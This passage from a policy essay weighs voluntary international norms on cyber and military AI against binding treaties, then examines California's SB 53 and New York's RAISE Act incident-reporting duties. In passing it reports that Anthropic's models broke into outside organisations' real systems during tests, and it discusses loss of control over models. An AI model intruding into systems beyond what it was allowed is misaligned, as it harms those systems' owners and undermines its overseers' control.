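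Voluntary texts also give states shared terms and a standard to cite in a complaint. The AI declarations are less useful for such complaints than the cyber norms. When the EU condemned the Viasat attack in 2022, it could point out that Russia had accepted the UN framework. Russia, China and the United States have not accepted the 2026 REAIM document, so a state accusing one of them would have to rely on norm F or on international law.

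A government can also put a voluntary norm into practice through its own laws, whatever its rivals do. *How the EU implements the UN cyber norms*, a study by the European think tank interface, finds that many EU measures match the norms in substance, although the EU rarely presents them as implementing the norms. Better protection for hospitals is useful either way, but the EU might have passed the same measures without the UN, so it is hard to know how much credit the norms deserve.

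### The case that they crowd out binding rules

Critics of voluntary norms fear that weak promises are made in place of stronger ones. ICT4Peace's *The Weaponisation of Cyberspace and a New “Global Mechanism” at the UN* treats the lack of any real means of enforcement as a basic weakness of the cyber accords. Governments that want binding rules have made little progress. RUSI's *UN Norms* calls the 2015 agreement the high point of the UN cyber talks and says that the 2025 report added little because states did not wish to go further.

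New norms on AI were among the proposals that failed in those talks, although norm F already covers attacks carried out with AI. EU Cyber Direct observes that the Global Mechanism has since inherited the eleven norms and the dispute over binding rules.

That history shows that a voluntary list can become the most that governments will agree to, but not that the list prevented a treaty. The governments that blocked stronger rules had their own reasons for doing so, and the same is true of those that oppose binding rules on AI. Trump told the UN General Assembly in September 2026 that the United States rejects any "globalist scheme" to control the technology. The United States would not endorse even the non-binding A Coruña text, so it was unlikely to have signed a treaty if the summits had never happened.

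Displacement is a more realistic danger among the countries that do attend. Many of them want a treaty on autonomous weapons, and every summit on broader principles takes time and attention their diplomats could have spent on it. Overlapping forums add to the burden. States held their first informal UN exchanges on military AI in Geneva from 15 to 17 June 2026. GCSP's *AI in the Military Domain* (2026) suggests these exchanges could lead to a single forum for military AI, but says this is unlikely to be easy because the great powers are reluctant to make norms together.

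One way to avoid the choice is to start with conduct that is already illegal. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked the Security Council to begin with small agreements that every country could accept, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons. He then wanted it to build ways for governments to verify one another's promises. A 1972 treaty already bans biological weapons, so such a promise would name a clear act and rest on existing law. It would still be hard to verify, because the treaty has no inspectors.

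### What a legal duty adds

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the most powerful models to report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. From 1 January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will require large developers to report incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

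Unlike the international promises, these laws specify who must report and penalize those who don't. They also bind companies directly, so nobody has to prove that a government tolerated or supported the companies.

However, a legal definition can be too narrow. Under SB 53, a developer's loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. Anthropic's models broke into outside organisations' real systems during tests but hurt no one, so the company would probably not have had to report those incidents as a loss of control. A law can punish a company for hiding incidents it knows about, but SB 53's reporting deadline starts only when the developer discovers one, so a company that never looks has nothing to report. Anthropic found the first three of its incidents by searching old records.

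These laws also do not cover the conduct that norm F was written for. They govern developers, so a foreign intelligence service that uses its own AI agent to black out Eastmere has no duty to report anything to California or New York.

They could still make the US-China channel more useful. American officials can warn Beijing only about incidents the government knows of, and companies will usually know first. Under SB 53, companies currently send their reports to California's emergency services office, and neither Washington nor Beijing has published a procedure for passing a company's report to the other.
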